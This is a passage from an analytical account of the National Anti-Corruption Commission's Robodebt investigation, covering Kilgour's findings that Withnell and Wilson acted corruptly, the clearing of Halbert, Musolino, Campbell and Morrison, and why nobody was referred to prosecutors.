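The NACC announced the investigation on 18 February 2025 without giving Nettle's reasons. In *National Anti-Corruption Commission to investigate Robodebt referrals* (2025), it explained that publishing them could prejudice the investigation or unfairly harm reputations. But an unpublished draft had included Nettle's conclusion that each referral "raises a corruption issue". Greens senator David Shoebridge obtained the draft under freedom of information law. In the Greens' *NACC's FOI Cover-Up of Independent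 Robodebt Corruption Conclusions Exposed* (2025), he accused the NACC of deliberately hiding what Nettle had found.

The accusation is overstated. The NACC's chief executive, Philip Reed, sent the same conclusion to all staff on the day of the announcement, and the NACC released his email in April 2025, four months before Shoebridge's complaint. The conclusion also added little to the announcement, because the NACC can investigate only corruption issues. Few readers would have known that, though, which also makes it hard to see what harm the sentence could have done.

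Shoebridge had a better point about Brereton. Neilson (2025) reported in *'Corruption issues' revealed in hidden robodebt email* that Brereton had made suggestions on the draft announcement of the second decision. Robertson had already criticised him for helping to write the announcement of the first, and Furness had published her findings less than four months earlier. The NACC had promised that Brereton would take no part in the investigation. Editing a press release arguably did not break that promise, but it repeated part of the conduct that had undone the original refusal.

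Anthony Whealy, a former judge, wanted someone with no connection to the NACC to run the investigation, according to Pearls and Irritations' *NACC ambiguity on Robodebt investigation 'worrying', says KC* (2025). The NACC instead gave it to Kilgour, with Nettle as chief adviser. Kilgour had joined the NACC two months before Rose made the original decision, and Brereton had sent Kilgour a draft of the public statement in March 2024. The NACC replied that Kilgour had not made that decision and had no conflict involving any of the six people referred.

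### Which of the NACC's reasons survived

The prediction about new evidence was right about documents. The NACC demanded records from DSS, the agency that had replaced DHS, and PwC, but the two agencies produced largely material it already had. The prediction was wrong about testimony, since the investigation produced key admissions. The former royal commission employee whom Rose and Gauntlett consulted in 2023 had said that the main difficulties were missing paperwork and people's recollection of events. More questioning could solve the problem of recollection, which more documents were never likely to do.

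The argument that other bodies were already acting has proved the weakest. The AFP was looking at testimony given to the royal commission, and the APSC had no power over Morrison. The APSC was judging the five public servants by a different standard from the NACC's. In Campbell's case, the APSC's reviewer found that she had breached the Code 12 times, and the NACC found that she had not been corrupt. A disciplinary inquiry could not have determined whether she had been corrupt, and by June 2024 it could not have led to a penalty for any of the five.

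The NACC was right about remedies. Its investigation compensated nobody and led to no referral to prosecutors. It also made no recommendations, because it concluded that the government had already carried out the relevant ones from the royal commission. Anyone who thinks a corruption finding matters only for its consequences can still defend the NACC's initial refusal to investigate on this ground.

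The NACC feared that an investigation would produce results that conflicted with the Royal Commission's, and this happened when Kilgour cleared four of the six people referred. The NACC's lawyers had warned in August 2023 that some of Holmes's findings were stronger than others and that the NACC might well reach different conclusions. The NACC treated this as a reason not to investigate, but it was a better reason to investigate, because the people subject to any weak findings had the most to gain from having them re-examined.

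The investigation also burdened the six, who all had to give evidence again in 2025, two years after the royal commission finished. The NACC caused part of that delay. In September 2023 its first assessor recommended investigating the five public servants, but the investigation began 18 months later.

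## Whether the six people acted corruptly

Holmes and Kilgour worked largely from the same documents, and both concluded that officials had given cabinet and the Ombudsman misleading information. They disagreed about what the people involved knew and intended. Kilgour cleared four of the six. She found that the other two had acted corruptly, but rejected part of what Holmes had concluded about them.

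### The test for corruption

The NACC investigation covered the events of 2015, 2017 and 2018 that Holmes had identified in the referrals, rather than Robodebt as a whole. Kilgour took evidence from more than 40 witnesses, mostly in the private hearings, then showed the six people her proposed findings and considered their replies. Wilson's lawyers were still contesting the proposed findings about her on 27 January 2026, six weeks before publication.

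Kilgour relied on two parts of the definition of corrupt conduct in section 8 of the NACC Act. Paragraph (1)(a) covers conduct that harms, or could harm, the honest or impartial performance of an official's duties. Paragraph (1)(b) covers an official's breach of public trust, which usually means using a power for an improper purpose. Incompetence alone does not meet paragraph (1)(a). The High Court decided in 2015 that similar wording in New South Wales law was about the honesty of official work, not its quality.

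Wilson's lawyers argued that paragraph (a) could not apply to her, because nothing she did could have made the Ombudsman act dishonestly. Kilgour replied that section 8(3) extends the paragraph to an official's own conduct, so an official who performs her own duties dishonestly is corrupt whether or not she corrupts anyone else. She pointed to the official explanation of the law, which exempts undercover police who lie as part of their job. They would hardly need an exemption if performing a duty dishonestly were not otherwise corrupt. The NACC had never made a finding under either paragraph. Kilgour also held that Wilson and Withnell had breached public trust, so her findings do not depend entirely on this reading of paragraph (a).

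The standard of proof was the civil one, the balance of probabilities. Under *Briginshaw v Briginshaw*, a 1938 High Court decision, a decision-maker needs stronger evidence before accepting a serious and inherently unlikely allegation, such as that a senior official deceived a watchdog. Motive is not part of the definition of corrupt conduct, but Kilgour treated it as evidence of intention, and it was a major reason she found some officials corrupt and cleared others.

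### Withnell and the assurance to DSS

Holmes concluded that Withnell had set out to mislead cabinet. She wrote that he knew the scheme would use averaging and that DSS considered this unlawful, yet he was central to drafting a proposal that mentioned neither. Kilgour found him corrupt for separately deceiving DSS officers roughly a month before the cabinet committee met.

On 26 February 2015 Wilson gave Golightly what she called DSS's "bottom line": without legislation, DHS could not change the way it calculated income. The next day Withnell met two DSS officers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, and told them that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then directed a subordinate to change the draft. The new version no longer mentioned averaging and stated that the new approach would not change how income was assessed.

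Withnell admitted giving the assurance, so the question was whether he believed it. He told the royal commission that DHS had abandoned averaging, but he told Kilgour that averaging had remained possible, only as a last resort after an officer had checked every other source of evidence. His lawyers then submitted that there was too little evidence to establish what he had said at the meeting.

The plan's figures ruled out Withnell's second account. DHS staff could investigate fewer than 30,000 cases a year by hand, and the proposal promised about 867,000 reviews over three years, or 289,000 a year. DHS had no plans to hire the staff to do that many by hand. It had calculated the costs, and savings of $1.2 billion, by assuming that the system would automatically average the income of anyone who did not reply. Withnell accepted this under questioning. He also accepted that, on his account,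 cabinet had received an uncosted idea presented as a finished plan, which would have been a gross deception. Kilgour found the account "so fanciful as to be ridiculous" and concluded that he had lied to her to avoid admitting that he had always intended to use averaging.

A draft briefing from July 2015 also counted against Withnell. It recorded that 60 per cent of people in the scheme's pilot had not responded and that DHS had raised debts against them from tax office data. Withnell had edited the draft extensively, but said he must have missed that part.

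His lawyers also argued that DSS had not been fooled. They were partly right, since Kimber, McBride and their colleagues kept warning in March that the proposal might need legislation. Kilgour answered that Withnell had performed his duties dishonestly whether or not anyone believed him. She added that he would not have been excused even if Golightly had ordered the deception, though she thought it more likely that Golightly had simply demanded a solution. Witnesses described Golightly as a bully whose subordinates feared bringing her bad news, though several also called her honest. Golightly had died before the royal commission began, so she could not respond. Kilgour suggested in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report that Withnell was so worn down that he "gave up insisting on integrity in favour of a quieter life". She accepted that this might make him less morally culpable.

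Kilgour took a more generous view of Withnell's dealings with cabinet than Withnell's own evidence required. Withnell said he had always believed averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. If so, he must have known that the proposal misled cabinet by stating that no new legislation was needed. But he had never put this belief in writing, and the two subordinates who developed the scheme could not remember him mentioning it. Kilgour thought it reasonably possible that they had persuaded Withnell that averaging was lawful, and so was not satisfied that he meant to mislead cabinet. This explains the proposal's statement about legislation, but it explains less well why the proposal did not mention averaging, an omission Holmes had also criticised. Most likely, Withnell removed the references to averaging to get the draft past DSS, and the same document then went to cabinet.

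### Wilson, Halbert and the letter to the Ombudsman

Holmes made almost identical allegations against Wilson and Halbert. She concluded that both had misled the Ombudsman in 2017 by keeping quiet about the 2014 advice at a first meeting, by making false statements in a reply of 1 March, and by withholding the instructions on which DSS's lawyers had based the advice. Kilgour rejected the first and third allegations against both women. She reasoned that the meeting was only to settle the scope of the investigation, and that DSS's own lawyer had not suggested sending the instructions. She found that Wilson had acted corruptly over the reply of 1 March and an earlier one, and cleared Halbert completely.

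The earlier reply answered a request made on 19 February for any legal advice DSS had received about averaging. At 11 am on 23 February, a draft mentioned both the 2014 advice and a more favourable one DSS had obtained that January. At 3:35 pm Halbert's assistant emailed Wilson the favourable advice alone, and at 4:10 pm Wilson replied "Fine to go". The version DSS sent at 4:21 pm mentioned only the favourable advice. None of the people who might have made the change remembered it. When Kilgour's inquiry put the emails to her, Wilson conceded that she had probably made the change or ordered it, but denied meaning to deceive anyone. Kilgour would have been inclined to believe her if this had been the only reply, because two of Wilson's staff had also initially thought that the 2014 advice fell outside the request.

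The Ombudsman's office then asked specifically for the 2014 advice. DSS sent it on 1 March with an explanation that made it look out of date. DSS said that DHS had adjusted its process to meet DSS's concerns, that DSS had therefore stopped asking for legislation, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. In fact, DHS had kept automatic averaging. DSS officers had dropped their objection in March 2015 because they came to accept, or stopped resisting, DHS's argument that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the averaging DHS had long used as a last resort.

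Halbert suggested the sentence about DHS adjusting its process. But she had stopped working on the proposal before the critical days in February 2015, and became responsible for the scheme only three weeks before Christmas 2016. When she tried to find out why DSS had changed its mind, Wilson seemed not to remember and McBride in effect refused to help. Kimber sent her an email describing a "revised proposal" that DHS had presented at the 2015 meeting, so she could honestly have reached the wrong conclusion. She also had no past decision of her own to protect. Kilgour was not satisfied that Halbert knew the statement was false.

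Wilson approved the reply after having it for almost three hours. Unlike Halbert, she had dealt with Golightly herself in 2015. Kilgour accepted her evidence that Golightly had promised her there would be no averaging, and that she believed this promise when the proposal went to cabinet. But by mid-January 2017 Wilson knew that DHS was averaging, so she knew it had not made the change described in the reply. Kilgour inferred that Wilson feared being blamed, as the deputy secretary responsible for welfare law, if the Ombudsman found the scheme unlawful.

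The evidence for that motive is weaker than the evidence about the reply itself. Kilgour thought that Wilson must have had doubts well before January 2017. In late 2015 Kimber had asked her whether DSS should raise concerns with the minister, and she had told him that the government wanted to go ahead. Kilgour also reasoned that an official who had just discovered she had been so gravely deceived would have been outraged and reported it to her department head, whereas Wilson joined DHS the next day in presenting the scheme to the Ombudsman's staff. Wilson's lawyers objected that this was an assumption about how public servants behave, and that she had asked for legal advice at once. Kilgour answered that it was common sense. The objection has some force, because people often react to bad news at work by carrying on. The lawyers also argued that nobody had proved Wilson attended a presentation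 in March 2016 that would probably have shown her the scheme used averaging. Kilgour thought it more likely than not that she had, and replied that this one circumstance did not have to meet the *Briginshaw* standard as long as the final conclusion did.

Her finding does not depend on whether the Ombudsman was deceived, and his staff probably were not. In an appendix to his draft report, they accurately described how the averaging worked and concluded that the law did not authorise it. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and Kilgour could not establish why. The Acting Ombudsman then endorsed the scheme against his team's recommendation.

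### Musolino and the advice she gave

Holmes made two findings of dishonesty against Musolino, and Kilgour rejected both. Holmes found that in 2017 Musolino held back advice that averaging was unlawful, because she expected executives not to want it. Holmes also found that in 2018 Musolino told Leon, the new head of DHS, about a legal principle she knew did not exist, because she feared that her earlier failure would come out.

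In January 2017 Golightly emailed Musolino that she did not want to "scare the horses" by seeking outside legal advice. Two days later Musolino nevertheless emailed Jonathan Hutson, the deputy secretary in charge of the legal division, to recommend a full legal review of the scheme, including whether averaging was lawful. Golightly in effect turned the review down. Kilgour inferred that Musolino had been afraid to send the recommendation to Golightly directly, so Holmes was right that unwelcome advice was hard to give at DHS. But sending it to another executive of Golightly's rank was not dishonest.

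Musolino told Leon that, in principle, a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. No such principle exists in that form. It seems to be a garbled version of the principle that officials are not ordinarily obliged to make their own inquiries, which can justify refusing a benefit but not cutting one based on an average. Musolino got the incorrect version from the department's specialist lawyers, who had used it repeatedly against the scheme's critics. Leon, also an experienced government lawyer, did not spot the error either. In June 2018 Musolino proposed inviting the Ombudsman to examine the scheme again, which she would have been unlikely to do if she had been hiding its illegality. Kilgour expressly left open whether Musolino had shown enough skill and care, because that was not the NACC's question.

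### Campbell and the missing report

Campbell faced three allegations, and Kilgour rejected them all. The first was that she had knowingly been involved in misleading cabinet in 2015. Holmes thought it an extraordinary oversight for someone so senior not to notice that averaging had disappeared from the proposal. Kilgour found the oversight believable because DHS had 58 measures in that budget, Campbell was concentrating on their costs and had left this one to Golightly, and DSS was responsible for deciding whether it needed legislation. Finn Pratt, the head of DSS, had not noticed the problem either, and nobody had suggested that he meant to deceive cabinet.

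The second allegation was that Campbell stopped her staff from obtaining legal advice in January 2017, to keep the scheme's illegality from the Ombudsman. The timing does not fit the allegation, because staff kept exchanging drafts for three days after Campbell returned from leave on 10 January, which is when Holmes believed the work had stopped. The lawyers involved testified that nobody told them to stop. On 20 January Campbell wrote to colleagues that "we have to make sure" the scheme was in accordance with the law. Kilgour concluded that the most likely reason no outside advice was obtained was Golightly's reluctance to seek it.

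The third allegation was harder to decide. PwC finished a report on the scheme's problems in 2017 but never delivered it, although DHS paid the final invoice of $469,622. Holmes inferred that Campbell had stopped the report to protect the department's reputation and her own. Kilgour agreed that someone at DHS had probably stopped it, for fear of leaks and freedom of information requests, and that only Campbell or Golightly was likely to have made that decision. She thought Golightly, who managed the contract and had tried to influence the results, was more likely to have done so. Campbell had commissioned the review and let PwC present its criticisms to the minister, and she denied on oath that she had stopped the report. No document records who gave the instruction. This evidence is enough to clear Campbell, but the finding against Golightly rests on inference, and Golightly had died and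 could not contest it.

### Morrison and the question he did not ask

Holmes was more cautious about Morrison. She wrote that the evidence "raises for consideration" whether he knew that the cabinet proposal was misleading or "dishonestly refrained from making an obvious inquiry" that would have shown him it was. He had approved the February 2015 briefing that recorded DSS's legal objection, yet the proposal he took to cabinet the next month stated without explanation that no legislation was needed. Kilgour found that Morrison had not acted corruptly.

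Holmes had relied on the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers answerable for the accuracy of what they submit. Kilgour replied that ministers carry this responsibility even for other people's mistakes, so a breach of it is not evidence about a minister's honesty. She also found no evidence that Morrison had wanted officials to find a way around legislation, and accepted his denial. According to the Kyabram Free Press article *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, she found that he had not realised the proposal was misleading because of failings in the departments. On that view, he did not know cabinet was being misled, and he was not avoiding the truth by failing to ask.

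Holmes's account also weakens the second possibility. She wrote that if Morrison had asked Wilson why DSS had changed its position, Wilson would have told him that DHS had ostensibly given up averaging. Morrison would therefore have got a false answer by asking the obvious question, at least at first.

Holmes had also rejected as untrue Morrison's evidence that officials told him DHS had long averaged the income of people who did not respond. Morrison wrote that the NACC's findings showed his evidence about the practice was not untrue. A government sample that Kilgour cited in Campbell's case gives this some support. Officials had relied on apportionment, a method closely related to averaging, in 714 of the 1,117 sampled income updates, all of which had led to debts or tribunal decisions. But the sample covered 2003 to 2020, so it includes the Robodebt years and cannot by itself show what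 was normal before 2015. Evidence that the practice existed also does not establish what officials told Morrison about it.

### How far dishonesty can be inferred

Holmes tended to reason from what people had been told. If an official knew about averaging and the legal objection to it, and handled a document that left both out, she concluded that the official knew the document was misleading. Kilgour wanted evidence that the person had noticed the omission, understood it and had some reason to deceive. Without that, the same facts could describe a badly run department whose managers did not read closely or ask questions. Kilgour's approach fits a law that punishes dishonesty rather than poor work. It also explains how the APSC and the NACC could reach such different results on Campbell.

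Kilgour did not apply the approach evenly, however. She thought it very unlikely that Campbell, with her long and unblemished record, would risk her career to deceive cabinet. Withnell and Wilson also had distinguished records, but she found that both had deceived people. She accepted that Campbell had missed the changes to the proposal, yet she found it hard to believe that Wilson had not taken in a briefing on the scheme that reached her in February 2016. Wilson's involvement in the dispute over averaging justifies some of this difference, because it gave her reason to look for averaging. But the 2016 briefing is a weak basis for a finding of corruption. The reply of 1 March 2017 is much stronger evidence against Wilson, because it contradicted what she personally knew.

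### Why nobody was referred to prosecutors

Kilgour wrote that it would have been appropriate to refer both Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. There was not enough, because section 113 of the NACC Act prevents prosecutors from using what the two had told her. This excluded Withnell's evidence that he had written the misleading changes and had always known the scheme involved averaging. It also excluded Wilson's concession about the 2014 advice and her account of her conversations with Kimber.

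In the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report, Kilgour states that their earlier testimony to the royal commission would be admissible against them, citing section 6A of the Royal Commissions Act. This is doubtful, because section 6A deals with whether witnesses must answer questions that could incriminate them. Section 6DD generally makes a witness's answers inadmissible against them in criminal proceedings, except for offences under the Act, such as giving false testimony. If section 6DD applies, prosecutors would have had even less evidence than Kilgour assumed. To prove what Withnell said in February 2015, they would have relied mainly on other people's memories of the meeting.

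The outcome angered some of the scheme's victims, and Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* took its title from one victim's reaction. A reasonable objection is that Kilgour should have sent the evidence to prosecutors and let them decide. They would not have been obliged to lay charges, and they apply a lower test than hers, asking whether there is a reasonable prospect of conviction rather than whether the evidence already proves guilt. A referral would probably have made no difference in Wilson's case, because Kilgour concluded that no rational jury could rule out an innocent explanation on the admissible evidence. She was less emphatic about Withnell, writing only that reasonable doubt would remain, so the objection is stronger in his case. But if section 6DD excludes his royal commission testimony as well, prosecutors would probably have reached the same conclusion as Kilgour.
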